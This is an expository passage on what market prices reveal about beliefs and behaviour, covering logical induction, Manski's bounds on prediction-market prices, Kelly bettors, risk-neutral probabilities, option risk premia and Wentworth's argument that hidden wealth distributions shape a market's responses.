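The share in Grossman's example, priced 4 dollars below what the traders expected it to pay, still meets this condition if 4% is the normal reward for that much risk. This makes the condition hard to test, because a predictable gain could come from either mispricing or a reward for risk, and telling them apart requires a theory of how large the reward should be.

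People with the same information set can differ in what they work out from it. An analyst who has spent a month on a company's public accounts may foresee an error in its share price that a neighbour with the same accounts could not. Yudkowsky says that you assess a market's efficiency relative to your own intelligence, so his version of efficiency takes account of your ability to reason as well as the facts you start from.

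### A market of computer programs

This idea has an exact version for an observer limited only by computing power. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) wanted a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has proved or refuted. Standard probability theory has trouble with such claims. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from the rules of arithmetic, so the laws of probability require you to be at least as sure of it as you are that 1 + 1 = 2. But 10% is a more sensible probability for someone who hasn't calculated the digit.

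"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. For every sentence in a formal language, such as that of arithmetic, there is a contract that pays 1 dollar if the sentence is true. Its price on a given day is the probability the reasoner assigns to the sentence that day. An observer can read the reasoner's belief directly from the price, because the price is defined as that belief. The belief counts as reasonable if no one can make unlimited money by trading against it.

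The traders are computer programs. On day n, each program produces a set of orders that can depend on every price up to and including that day's. It must do this in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps can grow no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. According to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, this limit is not crucial to the definition. A program can trade sentences without interpreting them. For example, one simple program compares the price of a sentence with the price of its double negation, then buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one.

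A separate process slowly produces proofs. By day n, for instance, it might have found every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. A program exploits the market if its possible losses stay within some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A gain or loss is possible if it is consistent with what the process has proved so far. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a program buys one contract a day. If the proof arrives on day 20, the program always has less than 10 dollars at risk. By day 100 it has spent 50 dollars on contracts worth 100 dollars, and its profit keeps growing by 50 cents a day.

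A program can also exploit prices without learning which of them is wrong. Garrabrant and colleagues consider two sentences, neither of which can be proved, although it can be proved that at least one is true. Ten contracts on one at 20 cents and ten on the other at 30 cents cost 5 dollars in total and are worth at least 10. Similarly, an American who compared PredictIt with Betfair in 2016 could see, without knowing who would win, that the two prices for Clinton were inconsistent.

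Prices meet the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time program exploits them. This is efficiency relative to a whole class of observers at once, but it is a weaker condition than E[v | p, I] = p, which rules out a predictable error in any single price. The criterion allows such errors as long as no program can earn an unlimited amount from them.

### How the prices are set

Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that produces such prices, starting with the case of a single trader. Each day, it looks for prices at which this trader would place no orders, except perhaps to buy at almost 1 dollar or sell at almost nothing, where there is very little to gain. Such prices always exist because a trader's orders must vary continuously with prices. A trader who would buy at 40 cents and sell at 60 must do neither at some price in between. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees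 that suitable prices also exist for many sentences at once. The algorithm only approximates them, so the trader may gain up to 50 cents on the first day and half as much each day after, but always less than 1 dollar in total.

If orders did not have to change continuously with the price, the search could fail. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell otherwise would be right at every price, so no price would stop it trading. When orders have to change continuously, the prices of such sentences approach 50 cents so closely that no program can determine which side they are on.

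The algorithm combines infinitely many programs into one large trading firm. It gives each program a range of budgets and cuts back any order that could lose more than the budget allows. The firm takes a fixed fraction of each budgeted program's trades, and these fractions shrink quickly enough that the combined losses never exceed 2 dollars. If any one program could earn an unlimited amount, so could the firm. But the algorithm sets prices so that the firm can never gain as much as 1 dollar, so no program can exploit them.

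Tomorrow's prices depend on the list of programs, the order in which the algorithm takes them, the theorems proved by then and the whole history of prices. Even here, where the price is a belief by design, an observer cannot predict from a single price how the reasoner will revise it without also knowing the algorithm and its inputs.

### What the limit guarantees

Every price eventually settles, because if one kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a program could buy low and sell high forever. The price approaches $1 for every theorem and $0 for every refutable sentence, and the prices of related sentences come to satisfy the laws of probability.

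The prices can also become accurate before proofs are found. Suppose a program can quickly write down a sequence of true sentences that take longer and longer to prove. The price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 1 dollar as n grows, even if its proof won't be found for thousands of days. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results to start trusting the rest. If no program can predict the far digits of π, the price of a claim that one of them is a 7 approaches 10 cents.

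Both descriptions of efficiency hold in the long run. Among sentences that will eventually be proved or refuted, no polynomial-time rule can pick out a group whose average price stays away from the fraction that are true, provided that this fraction converges. Today's prices also come to match the reasoner's expectations of its future prices. Some sentences can be neither proved nor refuted, and their prices converge to values between 0 and 1 dollar. Like company shares, these sentences never reach a day when the facts fix their value, so a lack of predictable movement cannot show that their prices are close to the truth.

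The condition that the share of true sentences settles down matters because, without it, good prices can look badly calibrated. Suppose claims come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and one unpredictable digit of π per block decides whether its claims are all true or all false. The best price anyone could set for each claim is 50 cents. If the block of 1,000 turns out to be true, at least 90% of the first 1,111 claims will have been true. A later, larger block of false claims may then push that share far below 50%. Calibration figures for real exchanges can mislead in the same way when many of the contracts depend on one election.

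None of these guarantees limits how long the prices can take to learn. When Garrabrant and colleagues say that prices learn a pattern "in a timely manner", they mean that the error on the nth sentence on day n approaches zero as n grows. If you replaced all of the algorithm's prices for the first million days with 50 cents and left the later prices unchanged, the result would still meet the criterion, because no program can make an unlimited profit in a million days.

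No better algorithm could remove this problem entirely. Suppose you could calculate, for any sentence and any price below 1 dollar, a day after which the sentence would have to stay above that price if it were a theorem. You could then find out whether any sentence was a theorem by looking for a proof while checking whether its price was ever too low after one of these days. One of the two searches would always succeed, because the price of a sentence that is not a theorem settles below 1 dollar. But no procedure can decide, for every sentence, whether it is a theorem of arithmetic, so nobody can calculate these days. An observer who sees a price of 90 cents on day 1,000 therefore has no guarantee that it is close to the right probability.

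## The view that a price is a weighted sum of traders' beliefs

*Logical Induction* defines its prices as beliefs. On an ordinary exchange, traders with different opinions set the price by betting against each other, so an observer has to work out how the price combines those opinions. Whether the price equals the traders' average belief depends on how much each of them stakes. If it does, a price of 60 cents means that traders think, on average, that the event is 60% likely.

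### Manski's bounds

Manski complained in 2004 that researchers who called prices "market probabilities" had been vague about why, and that some simply cited Hayek. He worked out what a price would reveal about traders' beliefs in a simple market. In this market, traders care only about their average winnings, and each has a fixed budget. Traders with large budgets are no more optimistic than those with small ones, and no single trader trades enough to move the price.

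If a YES contract costs p dollars, anyone who thinks the event is more likely than p expects to gain on every contract and spends the whole budget on YES. Everyone else spends the whole budget on NO, which costs 1 − p. Let s be the share of traders who choose YES, and let the average budget be 1 dollar. The YES buyers then want s ÷ p contracts per trader in the market, and the NO buyers want (1 − s) ÷ (1 − p). Every YES contract needs a matching NO contract, so these amounts must be equal, which happens only when

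s = p.

A price of 75 cents therefore means that 75% of traders think the event is more than 75% likely. It doesn't show how much more, because a trader who thinks the event is 76% likely places the same bet as one who thinks it is 99% likely. At a price of p, the average belief is lowest if the YES buyers all believe barely more than p and everyone else gives the event no chance, which makes the average p × p, or p². It is highest if the YES buyers are all certain and everyone else believes barely less than p, which makes the average p + (1 − p) × p, or 2p − p².

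Manski applied this to a contract on Saddam Hussein's removal from power by June 2003, which cost 75 cents at the start of October 2002. The average trader's belief could have been anything from 56.25% to 93.75% (his paper misprints the upper figure as 0.935). The range is narrower when the price is close to 0 or 100 cents. It runs from 25% to 75% at a price of 50 cents, but from about 90% to nearly 100% at 95 cents.

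Letting traders learn from the price does not help the observer much. If they all move their opinions part of the way towards the price, those who thought it too low still think so, and the price does not change. A market whose traders nearly agree can therefore have the same price as one whose traders disagree completely.

Even when traders' beliefs are close together, the price in this model can differ from their average in a predictable direction. If beliefs range evenly from 75% to 85%, the average is 80%, but the price is about 77 cents, because about 77% of the traders put the probability above 77%. If the average belief is accurate, events with high prices will happen more often than their prices imply, and events with low prices less often. Researchers had long known this pattern from horse racing, where they call it the favourite-longshot bias.

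### What changes when traders limit their bets

Manski's traders would stake everything on a contract priced at 77 cents if they thought it was worth 78. *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) instead assumes that traders have logarithmic utility. This means that each doubling of a trader's money adds the same amount to their well-being, so losing half of it hurts as much as doubling it helps. Such traders bet more when they see a larger advantage, but they risk everything only if they are certain.

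A trader with wealth y who thinks the event has probability q wants to hold

y × (q − p) ÷ (p × (1 − p))

contracts, where a negative number means selling. Purchases and sales have to balance, so these amounts must add up to zero across all traders. The lower part of the fraction is the same for everyone, which leaves the condition that the sum of y × (q − p) is zero. The price must therefore be

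p = sum of (y × q) ÷ sum of y.

On this view, the price is an average of traders' beliefs, weighted by each trader's wealth. If one person with 100 dollars thinks an event is 90% likely and another with 300 dollars thinks it is 50% likely, the price is 60 cents, although their average belief is 70%. If wealth and belief are unrelated, the price equals the simple average, however widely the beliefs vary. Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggested that weighting by wealth could improve a forecast, since people who have judged well may have become richer.

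The exact result depends on logarithmic utility. Economists measure dislike of risk with a coefficient that is 0 for Manski's traders and 1 for logarithmic utility. In *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, Gjerstad (2004) found that when beliefs are symmetric around their average, a coefficient below 1 pulls the price towards 50 cents and a coefficient above 1 pushes it towards 0 or 1 dollar. The price is usually close to the average belief. It was within 0.8 cents of the average for several hump-shaped sets of beliefs at least 60 percentage points wide, with coefficients between 0.68 and 0.97, a range economists had estimated from other data.

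Gjerstad objected that Manski's bounds come from implausible sets of beliefs. A price of 40 cents can coincide with an average belief of 64% only if two-fifths of the traders are certain of the event and the rest give it a probability of just under 40%. He thought it more plausible that beliefs cluster around a single value. That is reasonable for many elections, but traders may well split into two camps if, for example, only half of them trust a rumour.

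Wolfers and Zitzewitz ran similar calculations for several forms of risk aversion. When beliefs ranged over 10 percentage points, the price was typically within one point of the average belief, except under Manski's assumptions about traders. The gap was larger when traders disagreed more or the price was close to 0 or 1 dollar. They concluded that Manski's assumptions gave the worst case, although he had suggested that they might give the best case.

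They also looked for evidence of what people believe. On the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush's victory cost 55 cents, and about 62% of people in opinion polls thought he was more likely to win than John Kerry. At that price, Manski's bounds allow an average belief between about 30% and 80%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz assumed that traders' beliefs resembled the public's and followed one of three common statistical shapes, then looked for beliefs that fit both the price and the polls. For every attitude to risk they tried, including that of Manski's traders, the average belief was between 54% and 59%. This was an easy case, though, because attitudes to risk matter least when prices are near 50 cents.

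A harder test used 1.4 million probability estimates from players in a free contest about American football games. Prices on a real-money exchange were close to the players' average estimate and, where they differed, tended to be further from 50 cents. This is the opposite of what Manski's model predicts and fits traders who are more cautious than those with logarithmic utility. However, the players were not the people trading on the exchange, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz left out the roughly 40% of players who often gave estimates of 0 or 100%, reasoning that many were gambling to win the prize. The result makes Manski's model look unrealistic, but it does not show that prices always match the average belief of the people who set them.

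### Average beliefs and good forecasts

The economist Alex Tabarrok thought the dispute missed the point. In his 2004 Marginal Revolution post *More on what Prediction Markets Mean*, he accepted that a price need not be the traders' average belief and asked, "But who said it was?" He argued that supporters of prediction markets claim that prices forecast events well, and that Manski had not shown that any other way of combining people's information does better. Manski did propose surveying people for their probabilities and rewarding them for accuracy, but he did not compare this method with market prices.

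Tabarrok's distinction matters because the average belief is not always the best estimate either. In *Condorcet Markets*, Airiau, Dupuis and Grossi (2023) considered traders who start out thinking two outcomes equally likely and then each receive an independent clue of known reliability. Suppose one trader's clue is 90% reliable and favours outcome A, while two others have clues that are 60% reliable and favour B. Their beliefs in A are 90%, 40% and 40%. Someone with all three clues could multiply the odds, 9 × (2/3) × (2/3) = 4, and conclude that A is 80% likely.

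If the three traders have equal budgets and logarithmic utility, the price of A is the average of their beliefs, about 57 cents. If they care only about average winnings, as Manski's traders do, the price is 40 cents, and anyone relying on it would choose the wrong outcome. Airiau and colleagues describe such prices as the result of an election. Manski's traders in effect vote with equal weight, whereas the best vote would weight each trader by log(r ÷ (1 − r)), where r is the reliability of their clue. In this example, the well-informed trader would then outweigh the other two together.

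The average falls short of 80% because each trader starts from 50%, and averaging the beliefs counts that starting point three times. The two weak clues also lower the average more than they should. In Grossman's model, traders avoid this by inferring everyone's information from the price, but the traders here take the price as given and keep their opinions. An observer who knows that a price equals the average belief still needs to know how much evidence the traders share before adopting the price as an estimate.

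### How money moves to traders who were right

A price can become more accurate over time even if no trader changes their opinion, because traders with better opinions win money and their opinions then count for more. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) studies this effect in a market where everyone follows the Kelly rule. Under this rule, traders stake the fraction of their money that makes it grow as fast as possible over many bets. This leads to the same choices as logarithmic utility, so the price is again a wealth-weighted average of traders' beliefs.

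Someone who thinks the probability is q, when the price p is lower, stakes a fraction (q − p) ÷ (1 − p) of his or her money on YES. If the event does not happen, the stake is lost, and what remains is

(1 − q) ÷ (1 − p)

of the original amount. If it does happen, each dollar staked becomes 1 ÷ p dollars, and adding this to the unstaked money gives

q ÷ p

times the original amount. The same two formulas hold for people who bet on NO. A trader who believed 90% when the price was 60 cents ends up with 1.5 times as much money if the event happens and a quarter as much if it doesn't.

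Bayes's rule gives the same formulas for an imagined person who is unsure which trader has the right probabilities and whose confidence in each trader equals that trader's share of the money. After the event happens, this person should multiply their confidence in each trader by q ÷ p, the same factor that multiplies the trader's wealth. Economists call such a person a representative agent, meaning a decision-maker whose choices would match those of the whole market. The representative agent learns from each event even if none of the real traders ever changes their mind.

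This also limits how inaccurate the prices can be. After a series of events, a trader's share of the money is their starting share multiplied by the probability they gave to the whole series of outcomes, divided by the probability the market's prices gave to it. That share cannot exceed 1, so the prices must have given the actual outcomes at least the trader's probability multiplied by the trader's starting share. Measured by logarithmic loss, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities, the market's total loss therefore exceeds the best trader's by at most ln(1 ÷ that trader's starting share). If the best trader started with 1% of the money, the limit is about 4.6, regardless of the number of events. This holds for any sequence of outcomes, but it only limits the market's loss relative to the best trader's, so prices can still be very inaccurate if no trader has good opinions.

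Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 traders who started with equal wealth and each held a fixed, random belief about the probability of an event. The event had a 50% chance of happening in each round. Over 150 rounds, the price closely followed the proportion of rounds in which the event had happened. After the event had happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds, the traders who put its probability at about 67% had the most money, and the distribution of wealth matched the one that Bayes's rule would give.

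### Two markets with the same price

Under this process, an observer can learn little about the next price from the current one. Suppose that all traders follow the Kelly rule and never change their beliefs. In market X, everyone thinks an event has a 60% chance of happening each time it comes up. In market Y, the traders who own half the money think the chance is 90%, and those who own the other half think it is 30%. The price is 60 cents in both markets.

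If the event happens, nobody in X has won or lost anything, and the price of a contract on the next such event is still 60 cents. In Y, the optimists' share of the money grows by a factor of 0.9 ÷ 0.6, from 50% to 75%, and the pessimists' share shrinks to 25%. The next price is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75.

If the event does not happen, the optimists' share falls to 12.5% and the next price is 0.125 × 0.9 + 0.875 × 0.3 = 0.375.

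| | Price now | Next price if the event happens | Next price if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market X | 60 cents | 60 cents | 60 cents |
| Market Y | 60 cents | 75 cents | 37.5 cents |

Someone who thinks the event is 60% likely expects no average change in either price, because 0.6 × 75 + 0.4 × 37.5 = 60. Both prices can therefore be efficient relative to the same observer, who has equal reason to adopt either. But if the event happens three times in a row, the price in Y will rise to about 88 cents, while the price in X will not have moved.

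With Kelly traders, the size of the first movement depends on V, the wealth-weighted variance of their beliefs. The price rises by V ÷ p when the event happens and falls by V ÷ (1 − p) when it doesn't. V is 0 in X and 0.09 in Y. An observer can't detect this difference from the price itself, but might suspect it from the amount of betting, since nobody in X has a reason to bet, while the optimists in Y stake three-quarters of their money.

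Even someone who knew every trader's beliefs and wealth might misjudge how the price in market Y will move. Many gamblers stake only part of what the Kelly rule recommends, to reduce their risk. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to using the full rule with a belief between the gambler's own and the market price. If everyone in Y staked a fifth of the recommended amount, the price today would still be 60 cents, but it would rise to only 63 cents if the event happened and fall to only 55.5 cents if it did not.

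### When the price includes insurance

In all these markets, the event affects traders only through their bets, whereas the hotel owner who feared a hurricane bought a contract as insurance. To see how large the resulting risk premium can be, imagine a valley where everyone agrees that the chance of a flood next year is 2%, and where a flood would cut everyone's income from 100,000 dollars to 50,000. With logarithmic utility, an extra dollar is worth twice as much to someone whose income has halved. The price of a contract that pays 1 dollar if there is a flood is then

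(0.02 × 2) ÷ (0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × 1),

or about 3.9 cents. An observer who read this as a probability would think a flood was almost twice as likely as anyone in the valley believes. The premium of 1.9 cents would shrink if people elsewhere, whose incomes do not depend on the flood, could sell insurance to the valley.

Observers who want a forecast have to remove the premium, just as they would have to remove the discount in Grossman's model. Stefania D'Amico published such an adjustment for interest rates in a Chicago Fed newsletter. She later told the news service MNI that people should not take the prices of federal funds futures (contracts on the US central bank's interest rate) "at face value".

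In *Market-Based Probabilities*, Feldman, Heinecke and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis (2015) argue that policymakers should often use probabilities calculated from prices without removing the premium. They call these market-based probabilities, which finance textbooks usually call risk-neutral probabilities. They reason that a policymaker acts on behalf of households and so should value money in each possible future as households do.

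Suppose that a small improvement to flood defences costs each household 3 cents whether or not there is a flood, and prevents 1 dollar of damage if there is one. The benefit is 2 cents when weighted by the 2% chance of a flood, but 3.9 cents when weighted by the price. People in the valley would be better off with the improvement, as the price-weighted figure implies, because it saves them money when they need it most.

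Critics had pointed out that statistical models forecast better than market-based probabilities. Feldman and colleagues replied that the usual measures of forecasting accuracy leave out how much people mind each outcome, which is what a policymaker needs to know. They also argued that prices can represent households with different beliefs and incomes. Anyone who values a contract at more than its price will keep buying until one more contract is worth only its price to them, so everyone who trades ends up placing the same value on one more contract. An observer who accepts this argument will use the price to weigh costs and benefits without taking it to be the probability of the event.

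The argument works for small changes but can fail for large ones. *On the Use of Market-Based Probabilities for Policy Decisions* (Armenter, 2015) gives the example of a dam in a place with a 5% chance of heavy rain. Without the dam, people have an income of 1 if it rains and 5 if it doesn't. With the dam, they have 10.5 and 4.5, because it turns floodwater into irrigation. With logarithmic utility, they are better off with the dam. But if they expect it to be built, extra money in a rainy year is worth little to them, and the market-based probability of rain is only about 2%. At that probability, the dam appears to cost more than it is worth. If they expect no dam, the market-based probability is about 21%. The two probabilities differ because the price reflects the value of one more dollar in a rainy year, which the dam changes.

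Feldman and colleagues worried more about who trades. Their probabilities come largely from options, which few households buy or sell, and contracts on extreme outcomes trade least. When too little trading occurs to give a market price, the Minneapolis Fed uses dealers' quotes in its published figures.

### Whose valuation an option price reflects

A put option on a share index pays out if the index falls below an agreed level, so it works as insurance against a crash. For decades, people who bought these options lost money on average, and did worse than holders of other investments that rise when shares fall. One explanation is that investors in general fear crashes and will pay a lot for protection. Another is that the dealers who sold most of the options held a concentrated risk and charged extra for it. If the dealers' position explains the high prices, an observer can learn little from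 them about how the typical shareholder values money in a crash.

*The Decline of the Variance Risk Premium* (Dew-Becker and Giglio, 2025) uses synthetic options to try to separate the two explanations. An investor can imitate a put option by selling shares short, adding to the short position as the market falls and reducing it as the market rises. The paper calculates what this would have earned, before trading costs, on US shares from 1926 to 2022. The monthly results were very similar to those of real put options in the years when both existed, and the synthetic options would have paid out in all of the worst crashes. If ordinary shareholders had placed a very high value on protection against crashes, the synthetic options should also have earned less on average than a standard benchmark that allows for their exposure to the market.

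Over nearly a century, the average return on synthetic options was close to the benchmark or slightly above it. Real options did much worse than the benchmark until about 2010 and then caught up. Dew-Becker and Giglio measured this with the information ratio, which divides the average return beyond the benchmark by how much that return varies. The ratio for real options was −0.6 up to the spring of 2012 and 0.09 afterwards, while the ratio for synthetic options did not change significantly. Over the same period, dealers went from consistently bearing the risk of large market movements to bearing little or none of it.

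This favours the dealer explanation. In Dew-Becker and Giglio's model, ordinary investors can at first buy options but not sell them, so the price depends on whoever wants protection most. Boomville's houses were overpriced for the same reason. Once everyone can sell options, the premium disappears.

The test depends on some strong assumptions. About a fifth of the variation in the synthetic options' returns was unrelated to the overall return on shares, and if investors particularly disliked that risk, the comparison would understate their fear of crashes. Dew-Becker and Giglio found that plausible amounts of such dislike would not overturn the result for the full period. High trading costs would also have prevented most investors from using the strategy, although the test requires only that share prices reflected what investors wanted each day. In an earlier version of the work, *Risk Preferences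 Implied by Synthetic Options*, Dew-Becker and Giglio (2023) acknowledge that a model without trading obstacles could always be made to fit the gap.

If the dealers' explanation is right, a policymaker who took market-based probabilities from option prices in the 1990s would have given crashes more weight than most shareholders did. This distortion had largely disappeared by 2015, when Feldman and colleagues published their proposal, but an observer could not have detected the change from a single day's option prices.

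## The view that prices hide what decides a market's behaviour

Option prices seem to have depended on the dealers' position, and Wentworth thinks something similar is true of markets in general. He grants that market prices may be efficient, but he thinks that whether a market accepts a trade depends on which participants own what. Someone who sees every price may therefore still be unable to predict how the market will respond to an offer.

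He made this argument in 2019 while discussing when people may treat a system as if it had a utility function. A utility function gives every possible outcome a score, and a system has one if it always moves to the higher-scoring outcome when it can. The usual reason for expecting this of capable systems is that others could otherwise exploit them. Someone who will pay a penny to swap an apple for a pear, a penny to swap the pear for a plum, and a penny to swap the plum for the original apple ends up with the same apple and three fewer pennies. A system has no money pump if no sequence of trades extracts resources from it without giving it anything in return.

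Soares's dialogue separates this from a second property, which is taking certain gains. A system has this property if it never refuses a set of trades that would leave it with more of something and no less of anything else. Suppose a system owns both peppers and mushrooms, and refuses to trade a mushroom for a pepper. It should then be willing to trade a pepper for two mushrooms, because making both trades would leave it one mushroom better off than making neither. Wentworth argues that competition tends to eliminate systems with money pumps, but that there is no equally strong reason to expect the second property, and a system without it need not have a utility function.

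In Wentworth's simplest example, two friends share a pizza and must agree on any change to it. One cares only about having pepperoni and the other only about having mushrooms. Whichever topping they start with, the friend who wants it will veto a swap. Nobody can take their money through a series of trades that ends where it began, but no set of scores for pizzas describes what they do. If one topping had a higher score, they would agree to swap the other for it, and if the scores were equal, a penny would be enough to persuade them to switch. Wentworth showed that any preferences without cycles, over a finite number of options, can be described by a committee like this, in which every member has a utility function and a veto.

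A system's preferences can seem inconsistent only because an observer cannot see everything they depend on. Wentworth imagines a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. Someone who knew only that the traveller was in New York could not predict whether the traveller would agree to go on to Boston. In a market, the missing fact is how wealth is distributed among the traders. This distribution is part of the market's hidden state, the facts inside it that affect its behaviour but do not show in the price. Wentworth thinks outsiders can observe much of the wealth distribution in real markets, though, and he calls it internal because the market cannot choose it.

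### Peppers and mushrooms

The dialogue illustrates this with a market of two people. If p is the number of peppers someone owns and m the number of mushrooms, Alice's utility is log₁₀(p) + log₁₀₀(m) and Bob's is log₁₀₀(p) + log₁₀(m). A logarithm to base 100 is half the logarithm to base 10, so Alice cares twice as much about a 1% increase in her peppers as about a 1% increase in her mushrooms. Bob's tastes are the reverse. For one more mushroom, Alice would give up about

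p ÷ (2 × m)

peppers, and Bob would give up about 2 × p ÷ m. If a mushroom costs 3 peppers, each of them trades until his or her figure is 3. Alice then owns 6 peppers for every mushroom, and Bob owns 1.5.

These two ratios are reversed in the dialogue, so its example fails. An outsider offers the market 25,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms, or 2.5 peppers per mushroom, when the market price is 3. In the dialogue, Alice would accept this offer if she owned nearly everything, and Bob would refuse it if he did. With the correct holdings, both would refuse.

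Two markets with the same price can respond differently to a better offer. Suppose a mushroom's market price is 3 peppers, and the outsider will pay 60,000 peppers, but only for the full 10,000 mushrooms. If Alice owns nearly everything, she might have 120,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms. To make up for losing half her mushrooms, she would need √2 times as many peppers, or about 49,700 more, so she accepts. If Bob owns nearly everything, he might have 30,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms. He would need four times as many peppers to make up for the same loss, or 90,000 more, so he refuses.

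An observer who knows that the price is 3 peppers per mushroom can still predict that the outsider's offer of 6 would attract a seller, but not how many mushrooms the outsider would get. If the owner decided how many to sell at 6, Alice would sell about 6,700 and Bob about 3,300.

Soares did not dispute that a market could behave like this. He answered that his claim was that a good enough optimiser, meaning a system that reliably steers towards outcomes it prefers, will have estimates whose errors you cannot predict. He had never claimed the converse, that every system with efficient estimates is an optimiser. The converse would be much harder to defend, since a weather service with no preferences about the weather could publish forecasts that nobody can improve on. Soares's answer leaves Wentworth's point about prices intact. The dialogue's second answer, that able traders would make side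 contracts to capture the gains a market misses, challenges Wentworth more directly.

### Two markets with the same price and the same stock

Someone who could count the peppers could tell Alice's market from Bob's, because one contains four times as many as the other. In a stricter example, which comes from neither Wentworth nor Soares, two markets each contain 60,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, and a mushroom is worth 3 peppers in both.

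In the first market, Carol owns everything, and her utility is the square root of p × m, where p is the number of peppers she has and m the number of mushrooms. At the start, p × m is 1.2 billion. If she sells 10,000 mushrooms, she needs 120,000 peppers to keep p × m the same. She already has 60,000, so she will accept anything above 60,000 peppers for the mushrooms.

In the second market, Alice has 40,000 peppers and 6,667 mushrooms, and Bob has 20,000 peppers and 13,333 mushrooms. Following Wentworth, the market accepts an offer if the two of them can divide what they have afterwards so that neither is worse off. If they sell 10,000 mushrooms, the division that needs the fewest peppers leaves Alice with about 68,830 peppers and 2,251 mushrooms, and Bob with about 59,220 peppers and 7,749 mushrooms. Together they then have 128,050 peppers, 68,050 more than they started with, so any smaller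 payment would leave at least one of them worse off. If an outsider offers 64,000 peppers for the 10,000 mushrooms, Carol accepts, while Alice and Bob refuse.

The two markets are much harder to tell apart when the order is small:

| Mushrooms the outsider wants | Fewest peppers Carol needs | Fewest peppers Alice and Bob need |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 301.5 | 301.7 |
| 1,000 | 3,158 | 3,179 |
| 10,000 | 60,000 | 68,050 |

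Knowing the price is almost as good as knowing who owns what when the order is for 100 mushrooms. But if the order is for half the stock, an observer who knows the price and the totals but assumes the wrong owner will be wrong by about 8,000 peppers.

Carol's tastes are an average of Alice's and Bob's. At 3 peppers per mushroom, Alice's and Bob's holdings are each worth 60,000 peppers. Alice keeps two-thirds of her wealth in peppers and Bob keeps one-third, so together they keep half, as Carol does. As long as Alice and Bob each have half the wealth, their combined purchases match Carol's at any price, which makes her their representative agent. Yet she accepts an offer that they refuse. If Alice and Bob took the 64,000 peppers and each ended up with half the wealth, Alice would be better off and Bob worse off, and Alice's entire gain would not be enough to compensate Bob.

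### How trading changes the hidden state

Two markets that start with the same wealth can still behave differently later. Suppose the outsider raises the offer to Alice and Bob to 100,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. They can now both gain, but their preferences don't determine how they split the gain. After they finish trading with each other, a mushroom is worth about 17.9 peppers if Alice gets the whole gain and about 20.6 if Bob does, because Bob is keener on mushrooms and would have more to spend.

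Up to this point, an observer would have seen no difference between the two histories. The starting price was the same, the outsider made the same trade, and the market now holds 160,000 peppers and 10,000 mushrooms either way. But if someone now offers one mushroom for 19 peppers, the market will accept if Bob got the gain and refuse if Alice did. This is path dependence, where a system's response depends on how it reached its current state. No utility function over the market's total stock can therefore describe its behaviour, because the function would have to score 159,981 peppers and 10,001 mushrooms higher than 160,000 and 10,000 after one history but not after the other.

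Wentworth, replying to a reader, noted that economists call the possible divisions the contract curve. They usually add a rule to narrow it down, most often that everyone trades at a single price. He thinks this rule holds only approximately in real markets, where the result also depends on how market makers and day traders operate. An observer may therefore need to know about the trading arrangements as well as the holdings to predict the next response.

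The market is path-dependent and has no utility function over its total stock, but outsiders still cannot use it as a money pump. Suppose Alice and Bob have made every trade with each other that benefits one of them without harming the other. If an outsider could then make a series of trades and leave with some of their mushrooms, having given nothing in return, each trade would have left neither of them worse off. Alice and Bob could therefore have been just as well off with fewer mushrooms from the start, and one of them could have had the rest. They would then still have had a beneficial trade to make, which contradicts the assumption.

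Hidden holdings can also matter in a market that has a representative agent. Wentworth accepts that traders with logarithmic utility, such as those in the earlier markets X and Y, can be treated as one person who revises probabilities by Bayes's rule. Yet both markets started at 60 cents, and only the price in Y moved after the next result. Knowing that a representative agent exists is therefore not enough for an observer to predict prices.

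### When a market behaves like one person

Economists have long studied when a crowd of buyers can be treated as a single buyer. In 1953 William Gorman asked when total demand for each good depends only on prices and total income, not on how that income is divided among people. This happens only if each person's spending on each good rises in a straight line with income, and an extra dollar has the same effect on spending whoever receives it.

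Alice and Bob do not meet this condition. If Bob gave Alice wealth worth 30,000 peppers and a mushroom still cost 3 peppers, Alice would want 20,000 more peppers, while Bob would want only 10,000 fewer. Together they would want 70,000 peppers, but only 60,000 exist, so the price of a mushroom would have to fall. If Bob had the same tastes as Alice, the transfer would not affect the price, and an observer could ignore who owned what.

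According to *Lecture 0*, a set of economics slides on an Oxford University website, one can construct a weaker kind of representative agent whenever markets are complete. The slides add that redistribution can still matter, because the distribution of wealth can affect the total outcome. The equilibrium stops depending on that distribution only when the straight-line condition also holds.

Without conditions such as Gorman's, little can be said about a market as a whole. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, explains results from the 1970s by Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu about excess demand, the amount of each good that people want at given prices beyond what they already own. If every person is a textbook consumer, total excess demand has three properties. It changes without jumps as prices change, it stays the same if every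 price doubles, and its total value is zero because people can pay for what they buy only by selling something else. Debreu proved that nothing else carries over from individuals to the market. For any pattern with these three properties, some set of textbook consumers would produce it, as long as no price is too close to zero.

Even if each person in a market chooses consistently, the market as a whole can therefore buy one collection of goods when another was available, and then do the opposite at different prices. A change in prices makes some people richer and others poorer, so different people's tastes carry more weight in what the market buys. Supply may also equal demand at several prices, and then even someone who knew everyone's tastes and holdings could not work out which price the market would reach.

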